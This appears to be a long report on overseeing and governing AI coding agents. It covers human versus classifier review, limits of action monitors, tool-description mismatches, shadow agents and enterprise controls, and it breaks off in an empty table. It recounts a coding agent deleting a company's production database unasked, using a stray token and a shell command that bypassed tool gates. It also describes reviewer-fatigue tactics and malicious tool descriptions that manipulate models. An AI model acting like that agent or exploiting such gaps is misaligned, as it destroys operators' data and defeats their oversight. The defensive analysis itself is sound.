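In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that compared people with auto mode's classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew the project as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

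The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than people at work. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which suits a classifier whose usual mistake, in Anthropic's earlier tests, was to misjudge what the user had authorized. The announcement doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the study. A 75-point gap is still hard to dismiss, but it may be smaller for a careful engineer working on a live system. Anthropic still recommends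 that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, and both missed the same 110. Requiring both to approve would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have meant a prompt at every step.

### Should a person decide every doubtful case?

The evidence is against sending every doubtful case to a person, at least with ordinary prompts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the gate sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. No people took part, so the result depends on the assumed fatigue. The reliability of Anthropic's testers did decline in a similar way, though it started far below the perfect reliability that Turan assumed.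 The simulation also suggests that an attacker could tire the reviewer with many harmless requests before sending the harmful one.

Prompts also tend to leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In most of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects on files.

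Defenders of human review can reply that people would consider each request more carefully if requests were rarer and better explained. They could point to Claude Code's users, who reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, people may reject a plan for many reasons besides safety.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests whether people judge requests better when they get fewer of them. People without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages. One group decided on all 18, and another decided on only ten because a model had already allowed the rest. The first group approved 40.3% of the excessive actions and the second 46.1%, so fewer prompts didn't help. But the second group still got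 ten requests within a few minutes, which is too many to test the effect of rare requests.

Members of a third group wrote their own rules beforehand. They mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

There is more evidence for giving people better explanations. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests. One was to send an approved auditor a report containing raw invoice rows that the user had said not to share. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5% when they also saw the exact arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. An interface that combined the same facts into one statement of the consequences lowered the rate to 24.2%, though this further drop could be due to chance. With that interface, the median decision time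 rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, so it doesn't show whether people would stay alert if almost all requests were harmless. A clearer display can also give false reassurance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

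The reply is therefore plausible, but it hasn't been tested where harmful requests are rare. It does make better use of people's time. A person would need more than three hours to review all 720 requests in OpenAI's sample at 16 seconds each, but under two minutes to review the three that reached the user, even at 33 seconds each.

People are most useful when they have a fact that the check lacks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person the cases their monitor marks "unknown" and stating what evidence is missing. In the disputed refund, the customer might say yes to "Approve a $60 refund of charge B?" without thinking. A better question is "Charge B is for order 4471, but you wrote 4417. Which order did you mean?", because only the customer can answer it.

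## What a check cannot decide when it does not see the tools

The software can ask the customer about order 4417 only because it has the record of charge B and information about what a refund does. Organisations often know much less about the tools their agents use. If a tool runs on another company's server, the gate may have only the tool's name, its description and the arguments of each call.

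### Four levels of visibility

Tool visibility is how much an organisation knows about which tools its agents have, which calls they make and what those calls do. Suppose an agent has a tool called `sync_folder`, which copies a folder either to private storage or to a public web page. A setting on the supplier's server determines where the copy goes, and the organisation can't read that setting.

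| What the organisation knows | In this example | Refusals that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exists | The agent has a tool named `sync_folder` | Removing the tool, or everything from its supplier |
| Its description | It "synchronises a folder" | Excluding a type of tool, such as any that says it deletes data |
| Each call | The agent called it on `/customers` at 14:05 | Refusing a particular folder, a call made too early or a tenth call within an hour |
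| Each call's effect | The copy would go to a public page | Refusing publication but allowing private backups |

An organisation can also have one level without those above it in the table. For example, a network log may record calls to a tool whose description nobody has read. To justify refusing a call, the organisation has to know the call's effect before it runs, since afterwards it can only refuse the next call.

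Most gates inspect individual calls but don't verify their effects. Soteria, for example, relies on tool contracts. There is no basis for such reliance with `sync_folder`, because nothing the agent can read establishes where the copy will go. If privacy is a requirement, every call to it is therefore an unsupported action under Lin and colleagues' definition.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

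An action gate is a kind of execution monitor, a program that watches another program's steps and intervenes just before a violation. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own, without reference to what might have happened in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair the violation.
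- Every violation becomes definite after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. One example is the rule that an agent must not cancel a reservation after the passenger has flown part of it.

A rule that every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation message fails the second condition, because a missing message can always arrive later. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller deliver the service.

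Rules about information flow fail the first condition. Suppose an agent must not reveal a customer's credit limit. Whether its message "we can't approve this order" reveals anything about the limit depends on what the agent would have written if the limit had been different. But a monitor sees only the message the agent actually wrote.

A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, such as a ban on all messages about credit. Any enforceable policy that excludes every violation works, even if it also excludes harmless runs. Schneider notes that the most extreme such policy allows nothing.

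Schneider also discusses a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and blocks every send in the second. But the rule works only if its author has identified every way to send a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". `sync_folder` can send data when it uses its public setting, although its name doesn't suggest this.

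### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider recognised that a monitor can't enforce some safety properties because it can't stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made this precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids a login for three time units after a failure. It can't prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can block the login. It can't enforce a rule that requires the system to deliver what a user requests within three time units. If no delivery happens, the violation occurs when the clock ticks, and the monitor can't block a tick.

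Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold. The policy must permit the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet. A program must be able to decide, for any finite history, whether it could belong to a permitted run. And every violation must come from an action the monitor can prevent.

In the online shop, a gate can enforce the rule that the agent must not refund a charge within a day of an employee's refund. The gate needs to see the employee's refund, but it doesn't need to control the employee. The gate can't enforce a rule that the agent must answer every complaint within an hour, because refusing tool calls doesn't produce an answer.

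The gate can block a call to `sync_folder`, but once it allows the call, it cannot stop the upload that follows on the supplier's server. Even if a network monitor detected the upload, the organisation could only take the page down after the leak. The gate therefore has to allow or refuse the call based on the information available at that point.

### Two histories that look the same

Control theorists had already studied decisions of this kind. *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) works out when a controller that can block some events and observe some events can keep a system within its permitted behaviour. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) restates the central condition, observability.

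Let K be the set of permitted histories, including unfinished ones, and L the set of all histories that could occur. P(s) is the part of history s that the monitor sees, and sσ is history s followed by action σ. For every pair of histories s and s′ in K with P(s) = P(s′), and every action σ that the monitor can control, observability requires that

sσ ∈ K and s′σ ∈ L ⇒ s′σ ∈ K

If two permitted histories look the same to the monitor, and an action it can control is possible after both, that action must be permitted after both or forbidden after both. A second condition, controllability, requires that no event outside the monitor's control can turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. Cai and colleagues note that a controller producing exactly the permitted behaviour exists if and only if both conditions hold.

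Let s be the history in which the supplier has chosen the private setting, and s′ the one in which it has chosen the public setting. The gate sees neither choice, so P(s) and P(s′) are both empty. The action σ is a call to `sync_folder` on `/customers`, which is possible after both histories. The organisation wants to permit the call after s and forbid it after s′. This violates the condition, so no gate can enforce the policy exactly.

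A gate can base its decision only on what it has seen, so it has to treat both cases alike:

| Gate's decision | Setting is private | Setting is public |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The backup runs | Customer data leaks |
| Block | The gate stops a harmless backup | The gate prevents the leak |

Deciding at random doesn't help. A gate that blocks the call with probability *b* stops a share *b* of the harmless backups and misses a share 1 − *b* of the leaks, so the two error rates add up to 100%. The same is true of a language model or a person who sees only the call. Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't help either, because the agent doesn't know the setting. Deferring the call helps only if somebody finds out the setting in the meantime.

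One extra field removes the dilemma. If the gate can read whether the destination is private or public before the call, it can distinguish the two histories, allow the backup to the private destination, and block the leak to the public one. The value it reads must still be correct when the call runs. If the field is wrong 5% of the time for both private and public destinations, the gate blocks 5% of harmless backups and misses 5% of leaks, so the two error rates add up to 10% instead of 100%.

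The words "wherever it is possible" suggest another remedy. Suppose the setting starts as private and the organisation can lock it, but still can't see whether anyone has changed it when it is unlocked. With the lock on, a sync can't publish anything, so the gate can allow every call. An organisation that needs the public setting for its website could leave it unlocked and block the agent's syncs. Either design is safe, but allowing both the public setting and the syncs would allow a leak. Cai and colleagues describe the general problem that combining two observable policies can produce one that isn't observable. There may therefore be no single least restrictive gate, so the organisation has to choose whether to give up the public setting or the agent's syncs.

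### Ordinary tools with hidden effects

Shell commands create the same difficulty even though the gate sees the full command, because their effects can depend on the project's files, as with the build command in Wu and colleagues' example. A rule against sending data from a shell also has to cover many methods, including web requests, code uploads and short scripts. Caper does a trial run of the command in a snapshot, which in effect adds the missing field.

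A tool that calls other tools can hide actions from the gate that checks an agent's calls. Suppose a shop's agent calls `resolve_complaint` on a supplier's server, which then looks up the charge, issues a refund and emails the customer. The shop's gate receives only the call to `resolve_complaint`. It can't detect or stop the refund inside, so the only certain way to prevent a forbidden refund is to block the whole call. The gate could check the refund separately only if the supplier's server sent its own calls back through the gate.

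A check can also be unable to see whether the user has approved an action. An MCP server can ask the user to confirm an action, but only if the application that runs the agent passes the question on. Some applications also ask for the user's approval before they forward a call, and the server can't tell whether they did. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired destructive tools with 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits. It calculated that if servers refused whenever they couldn't ask the user, then in 14.4% of the pairs the server would refuse an action that the user had already approved in the application.

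A tool may also change after approval. According to *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (2026), most MCP clients fetch tool definitions once, when they load, and don't check them again. A supplier can therefore offer a harmless tool, wait for organisations to approve it, and then change it. A client could store a fingerprint of each definition and ask for a new approval when the fingerprint changes. This would reveal a changed description, but not new code behind an unchanged one. Under the observability condition, the supplier's update is another event that the gate doesn't observe.

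Finally, the supplier writes a tool's description, and the model reads it before calling any tool. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that a malicious server can put instructions in the description that manipulate the model even if the agent never uses the tool. A gate on calls can't detect this influence, but it may still stop a resulting harmful call if the call itself looks wrong.

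### How often descriptions and code disagree

A description written in good faith may also be false, for example because a developer changed the code and forgot to update the text. The most detailed measurement comes from *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare each tool's description with its code.

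The wording of the question made a large difference. On 400 tools that people had also checked, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked whether a tool's description and code agreed. When asked whether they disagreed, it found all of them, but 21% of the mismatches it reported were false. Shi and colleagues therefore asked both questions and used a third prompt to settle conflicting answers.

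Of the 17,030 tools that had a usable description, 1,907 (11.2%) behaved differently from their descriptions. Such tools appeared on 35% of the servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Because 8.3% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, an organisation that chooses its suppliers carefully may encounter far fewer.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher than 11.2%. People checked 400 of the tools and overturned 8 of 200 "inconsistent" verdicts and 5 of 200 "consistent" ones. Because most tools were judged "consistent", even a small error rate among those verdicts implies several hundred missed mismatches. Applying both error rates to the full set gives about 13%, though five cases are a weak basis for that correction.

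Many of the mismatches matter little to a gate. The most common type, 35.4% of the total, was a description that promised more than the code could do, which usually makes a task fail rather than cause damage. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, were the main fault in 24.8%. That is about 470 tools, or just under 3% of those with a usable description. Some of the individual cases are serious:

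| What the description promised | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Converts a local PDF file to text | Uploaded the file to an outside service |
| Asks for the user's approval before submitting an order to an exchange | Submitted the order without asking |
| Runs queries "safely" on a salary database | Ran any database command and saved the changes |
| Repeats a message | Added a secret key to the reply |

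The PDF converter is a real counterpart of `sync_folder`, since its description suggests that the document stays on the user's computer. The order tool may be more dangerous than one with no description, because an organisation that believes the tool already has an approval step might not add its own.

In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 10,240 servers and found mismatches in about 13%. Shi and colleagues found them in 35% of servers, but they also counted exaggerated and vague descriptions, while Li and colleagues looked mainly for behaviour that the description leaves out.

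Even an accurate description may omit what a gate needs. MCP lets suppliers state whether a tool only reads data and whether it can be destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined these labels for 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. Suppliers filled in the label about destructive effects for 65.8% of the tools, but mostly for tools they also marked as read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% had a label that applied, and suppliers marked 3.1% as destructive. The study didn't run the tools, so it doesn't show how many labels are accurate.

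Samples of working or popular servers may make the labels look more complete than they are. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that 58.8% of the tools on 400 randomly drawn servers lacked these labels, compared with 41.5% in a curated collection.

### Governing what you cannot see

An organisation can block every unknown tool without knowing what any of them does, so the slogan "you cannot govern what you cannot see" is too strong. Schneider's stricter policy blocks unknown tools in practice. It prevents leaks through `sync_folder` as well as perfect knowledge of the setting would, but it also stops harmless work.

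Yao and colleagues estimated the effect of a milder policy, in which the application asks the user about unknown tools instead of blocking them. They took 269 destructive tools from a sample of 1,000 code repositories and paired them with 25 open-source applications. With default settings, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application asked about each tool that its supplier hadn't labelled as read-only or non-destructive, the figure would fall to 5.4%. But users would also have to respond to approval requests for 82.6% of the pairs with harmless tools, up from 32.5%. The software that selected those harmless tools had flagged them as suspicious, so the increase might be different for harmless tools in general.

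That many questions could undermine the protection, because the testers in Anthropic's study quickly stopped catching dangerous commands. The policy also still depends on the suppliers' labels, since the remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that appear to be labelled safe. When Yao and colleagues included destructive tools that their software had first overlooked, that share rose to at least 10.6% across all 41 applications and toolkits.

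Suppose 2% of syncs would publish customer data, costing $5,000 each time, and the rest are backups that cost $10 each to block. Allowing every call loses an average of $100 per call and blocking every call loses $9.80, so the shop should block. If a blocked backup cost $500 instead, blocking would lose $490 per call and the shop should allow the calls, even though some would leak data.

A reliable destination field would reduce the loss to zero in both cases, so it is worth the smaller of the two losses each time, which is $9.80 per call in the first case and $100 in the second. Seeing more of a tool is worth most when false blocks and missed blocks are both expensive. When blocking costs almost nothing, the organisation can do without the tool. But the calculation depends on an estimate of what share of syncs would publish data, and an organisation that can't see the setting may have little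 basis for one. A malicious supplier could also raise that share to 100% without warning.

The slogan is correct about actions that never reach the gate, such as the file edits that auto mode didn't review. Blocking `sync_folder` doesn't keep the folder private if the agent can publish it from its shell.

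## Why organisations do not see all their agents' tools, and what they can still enforce

An organisation can block a tool such as `sync_folder` only if the agent's calls pass through something the organisation controls, and often they don't. An employee may have started the agent on a laptop, a supplier may have switched it on inside software the organisation already uses, or the agent may have a password that lets it reach the same system another way. An agent that runs without the knowledge or approval of the people responsible for security is called a shadow agent.

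### How much organisations say they see

The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 online survey with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. In it, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents within the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. If the 68% and 82% figures both cover all respondents, at least half of respondents reported high confidence and had also discovered unknown agents, because the two percentages add up to 150%.

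The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, interprets this as misplaced confidence, but the survey's wording allows a milder interpretation. According to the Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the 82% had found at least one "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT did not know about, which could be a small automated script. A team that searches carefully will also find more unknown agents than one that never looks, so a discovery can be a sign of good visibility. And because the survey counted respondents rather than agents, a company that missed one agent out of 500 counts the same as one that missed 400.

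Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. It sells software for discovering and controlling agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. That doesn't make the answers false, and the Alliance's own analysts interpreted them.

Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports another survey by the Alliance from the same month, this one paid for by the security company Zenity. In it, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 65% in the Token survey. For a random sample of 418, the sampling error would be about five percentage points either way, so the difference probably comes more from who answered and what they counted as an incident.

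Self-reports like these are decent evidence that unknown agents are common, but they can't show what share of agents is unknown, because respondents can't count what they haven't found. Software that observes activity directly gives a better estimate of that share. Adebayo (2026), in *Shadow AI is already inside your company*, reports that four in five AI tools observed by the security company Reco ran without IT oversight, and that small companies averaged 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees. But Reco sells a remedy for unsanctioned AI use, and an "AI tool" can be a chatbot that takes no actions.

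### Agents that nobody registered

To find shadow agents, a security team has to look for traces on devices, on the network and in cloud accounts. Microsoft (2026) describes how its product Agent 365 does this. On Windows computers, it can detect the personal agent OpenClaw, list the devices that run it, and block the common ways of starting it. Microsoft planned to add a map in June 2026 showing each agent's MCP servers, the identities it uses and the cloud resources those identities can reach. With such a map, a security team could learn about an agent's tools as well as its existence.

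When the product launched in May 2026, its detection on devices started with OpenClaw, and Microsoft said that Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent would follow soon. Automatic inventories of agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds were in preview. A team using the product then could have had a complete list of its OpenClaw installations but no record of a home-made agent, which may look like any other script that sends web requests. Software on company computers also does not find an agent on an employee's own phone.

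The team can roughly estimate how much it is missing if it has two independent ways of searching. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. If one search finds *n₁* agents, another finds *n₂*, and *m* agents appear in both, then

total ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

If a device scan finds 60 agents, network logs show 40, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 80. The combined list has 70, so about ten agents are missing from it. The true total is probably higher than 80, because an agent that is easy to find one way tends to be easy to find the other way too, and some agents are missed by both methods.

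Discovery also takes time, and the agent can act in the meantime. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59% of organisations in the Token survey monitored their agents only periodically. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. An agent that isn't retired keeps its credentials, and after a few staff changes perhaps nobody remembers why it has them.

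### Tool servers that staff install

An organisation can know about an agent without knowing all of its tools. In many agents, an employee can add an MCP server by pasting its address into the settings, which makes every tool on that server available. Organisations usually respond by keeping a registry of approved servers and requiring all calls to those servers to go through a single gateway.

Microsoft describes how its own IT department does this. Before a server enters the catalogue, its owner declares what its tools do, which data they touch, who may call them and where the server runs. Reviewers then check the server against that declaration and test whether destructive actions require consent. When an agent connects later, it compares the tool descriptions with the approved ones, and a change blocks the call. Like the stored fingerprint mentioned earlier, this check detects changes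 to a tool's description but not to its code.

A gateway also has to receive the calls it is meant to control. Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* describes the gateway for Foundry, the company's platform for building agents. This gateway handles only new MCP tools created in Foundry's web portal. It excludes tools that use managed OAuth (a common sign-in method), tools built on other interfaces, and every tool that existed before the administrator connected the gateway. Those older tools keep calling their servers directly until someone recreates them, so an administrator could see orderly traffic at the gateway while older tools bypass it. The documentation recommends checking that each tool's address points to the gateway.

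Network monitoring also misses servers that run on an employee's own computer, because their messages to the agent never cross the network. Microsoft runs local servers in containers, which limit the files and connections a program can reach, but it can only do this for servers it knows about.

### Agents inside purchased software

Suppose the online shop rents its helpdesk software, and the supplier adds an agent that reads complaints and issues refunds through the shop's payment account. The shop has built a gate for its own agent, but the helpdesk agent runs on the supplier's servers and never calls that gate. Such agents are fairly common. In the Token survey, 40% of respondents named rented software with built-in automation as a place where shadow agents most often appeared, compared with 51% for internal scripts and 47% for language-model platforms.

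The shop can't put its own check inside the supplier's product, so it has to negotiate. A useful contract would require the supplier to list the agent's tools, give notice before adding one, leave new agent features off until the customer turns them on, and hand over logs of each action. Some suppliers already offer part of this. Microsoft lists Zendesk, Egnyte and several other companies whose agents Microsoft customers can observe and control through Agent 365 without integration work. Customers of other suppliers get only what the supplier chooses to provide.

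A contract also gives the shop a claim against the supplier only after something has gone wrong, so it can't stop a refund. The supplier's logs contain only what the supplier records. The shop can enforce more in its own payment account. If the helpdesk's connection to that account has permission to read charges but not to refund them, the agent can't issue a refund, whatever tools it has.

### Credentials that open too much

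Agents often borrow an employee's login or share an account with other software. The payment provider's log then shows that the shop issued a refund, but not which agent issued it. The shop also can't cut off one agent without cutting off everything else that uses the account.

The remedy is to give each agent its own identity, with permission only for its task. Microsoft's IT department issues short-lived tokens, which are strings that a program presents in place of a password. Each token is valid only for one service and a stated set of operations. Where possible, Microsoft also ties the token to the program that requested it, so that other programs cannot use a copy.

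Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do when it reasons badly, but they don't detect the bad reasoning. Old tokens with broad permissions remain dangerous until someone finds and revokes them.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gives the hosting company Railway's in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

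The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a company's test copy of its system. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a deletion request to Railway's programming interface (API) with `curl`, a general-purpose command for web requests. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

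Crane published his post about 30 hours later, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and its customers were reconstructing bookings from payment records. Railway has since recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Crane also quotes the agent's admission that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the Replit agent's apology, this is weak evidence of the cause, but if it is accurate, the deletion was an unsupported action, because the agent had not established what the volume contained.

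The two accounts disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and writes that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, so each was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating one. Crane's claim is too strong, but these narrower tokens limit only where they work, not which operations they allow. PocketOS's domains presumably belonged to its live service, so a token for that project alone might still have been able to delete the live database.

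| Control | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|
| Discovery of shadow agents | No. PocketOS knew about the agent and had chosen it. |
| Registry of tool servers, or a gate on Railway's MCP tools | No. The agent used a shell command. |
| Gate on shell commands | Yes, if it recognised this web request as a deletion. |
| List of permitted network destinations | Yes, unless the staging job itself needed Railway's API. |
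| Token stored where the agent couldn't read it | Yes, if no other token was within reach. |
| Token valid only for changes to domains | Yes, by any route. |
| Delayed deletion | The deletion would have gone ahead, but PocketOS could have undone it. |

The domain-only token is the most dependable of these because Railway's server would have checked it. Every deletion has to go through that server, whether the request comes from an MCP tool, a script or a person. In Anderson's terms, the server was the only point in this incident where a check would always have been invoked.

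Before the PocketOS case, Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them in its dashboard, but not when they used the API. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed the difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

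Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that an agent therefore can't "go rogue". That is true only if the agent has no other access to Railway, such as through a shell and an old token on the disk.

### Logs that record events but not reasons

After an incident like this, an organisation needs to know what the agent was trying to do. Ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a program starting or a file changing, and leave the defender to work out why, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of how it runs its coding agent Codex internally.

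Codex can export a log of the user's prompts, the decisions to approve or refuse tool calls, the results of those calls, the MCP servers involved and the network requests that the software allowed or denied. When a security alert reports unusual behaviour, a second AI agent at OpenAI reads this log to separate likely mistakes from events that need attention, and the security team reviews its analysis.

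The same kind of record would help the shop with its mistaken refund. The payment provider's log shows $60 leaving the account at 14:05. The agent's log would add the complaint about order 4417, the lookup that returned order 4471, and the gate's decision to allow the refund anyway. To connect the two logs, the shop needs an identifier that follows the request from one system to the next. Microsoft says it is still working towards end-to-end logging of this kind. Its Foundry gateway doesn't record the details of tool calls, so customers have to get them from each server's own logs.

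Even a full log records the circumstances of a decision but not its cause. Detailed logs also collect private data. Microsoft leaves sensitive content out by default, which protects customers but may remove details an investigator needs.

Logging an action does not prevent it. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents in the Token survey said the action requires a person's approval, 24% said it must be logged, and only 11% said they block it automatically.

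### One unknown tool, five layers

Each countermeasure has gaps, so organisations combine them. For example, a clerk in the shop's accounts department might install an MCP server on her work laptop so that her agent can convert a supplier's invoice. The server's tool, `pdf_to_text`, secretly uploads each file, like the converter that Shi and colleagues found.

The first control is the registry, which doesn't list the converter. If the agent's software loads only registered servers, it won't load the converter. Microsoft is less strict. Automatic blocking is still a goal there, and for now someone who connects to an unapproved server gets a "friendly nudge" and a link to register it. In this example, the clerk gets that kind of nudge and ignores it.

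The gateway doesn't detect the converter because the server and the agent exchange messages inside the laptop. If the clerk had chosen a converter on the supplier's website, the shop's firewall could have blocked the connection, since the only permitted route to outside tools is through the gateway.

The next control is the credential service, which issues tokens only to registered tools. This would protect the customer database, but the converter doesn't need a token, because the agent opens the invoice with the clerk's own access and passes the file to the converter.

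The network restriction is the layer that works here. If programs on the laptop can connect only to approved destinations, the upload fails even if nobody knows what the converter is or does. The restriction would fail if the converter sent its copies to a large cloud-storage service that the shop also uses, because that service would be on the approved list.

The action gate receives the proposed call, including the tool's name and the invoice's path, before the upload happens. A gate that refuses every tool not on its list blocks the call, but one that refuses only tools with dangerous-sounding descriptions lets it through, because converting a PDF sounds harmless.

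Default denial, which refuses any tool not on the approved list, works wherever the organisation controls something the tool needs, such as the agent's configuration, the network connection or access to the data. It depends on the tool's identity, not its behaviour, so the partial view described in the previous section is less of a problem.

The clerk still has a stack of invoices to convert. She may email them to herself and use the converter at home, where none of the five layers applies. If the shop blocks the converter for 50 employees and ten of them do this, there are fewer leaks, but the shop can no longer see those that remain. Neither Microsoft nor the Alliance reports how often employees react this way. The Alliance advises against shutting down experiments because the places that produce shadow agents also produce useful ones.

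The shop should offer an approved converter and decide on requests for new tools within days. It should also limit who can open data that would do serious harm in the wrong hands. The server holding the data enforces this limit, so the limit also applies on the clerk's home computer, at least until she has a copy.

### Microsoft's catalogue and OpenAI's sandbox

Microsoft and OpenAI have both published accounts of how they govern agents. Microsoft starts by recording which agents and tools exist, while OpenAI starts by limiting what its agent can reach.

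InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* describes Microsoft's 2026 architecture as nine areas, including identity, data, security, evaluation and agent governance, connected by four functions. Policies set the rules, controls apply them while the agent runs, monitoring records what happened, and audits turn the records into proof. Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* lists four points where an agent's behaviour can be checked: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output.

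Microsoft restricts its internal agents' tools largely by restricting who can build which kinds of agent. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* explains that any employee can, without a review, make an agent that only retrieves information. An agent that changes data needs a more advanced building tool, and it has to pass reviews of security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI before it can enter the company-wide catalogue. New agents built by professional developers go into a register, and Microsoft expects them to meet its policies within 14 days. When an employee leaves, the company deletes that person's own agents.

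OpenAI's account covers one agent, Codex, on its developers' computers. From its sandbox, Codex can reach expected websites, can't reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Rules for commands let it read a server's status without asking but can block dangerous ones. Auto-review decides on requests to leave the sandbox. Administrators set the main limits, which developers can't override.

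A sandbox handles unknown tools better than a registry does, as long as the tools run inside the sandbox. A script that Codex wrote a minute ago isn't in any registry, but the sandbox still stops it from connecting to a forbidden site. The sandbox doesn't cover MCP tools, so OpenAI also needs something like Microsoft's catalogue for them. OpenAI's logs do at least record which MCP servers Codex uses.

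In the PocketOS case, OpenAI's network policy would have required approval for a request to Railway if Railway wasn't an expected destination. OpenAI also keeps Codex's own credentials in the operating system's protected store, but that setting wouldn't have protected a Railway token that a developer had saved in an ordinary file. Microsoft's rules forbid secrets in code and require short-lived tokens, so under them the token should not have existed. Unlike the network policy, though, those rules depend on employees following them.

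Neither company says how many harmful actions its arrangement stopped or how many legitimate ones it obstructed. Microsoft reports that unregistered servers are declining but gives no numbers. Both companies sell the products they describe, and Microsoft's account mixes controls it already runs with ones it hopes to have. The two accounts are best read as descriptions of designs from organisations with unusual resources, not as evidence that the designs work.

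### What the law requires and what standards bodies recommend

The European Union's AI Act will eventually make some logging and oversight compulsory. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for recruitment or for judging whether someone can get credit. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July.

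For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including the two just mentioned, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, it is 2 August 2028. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain the duties on logging and oversight. Other parts of the Act, including its list of prohibited practices, already apply.

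| | Status | Logging | Human oversight | Inventory of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
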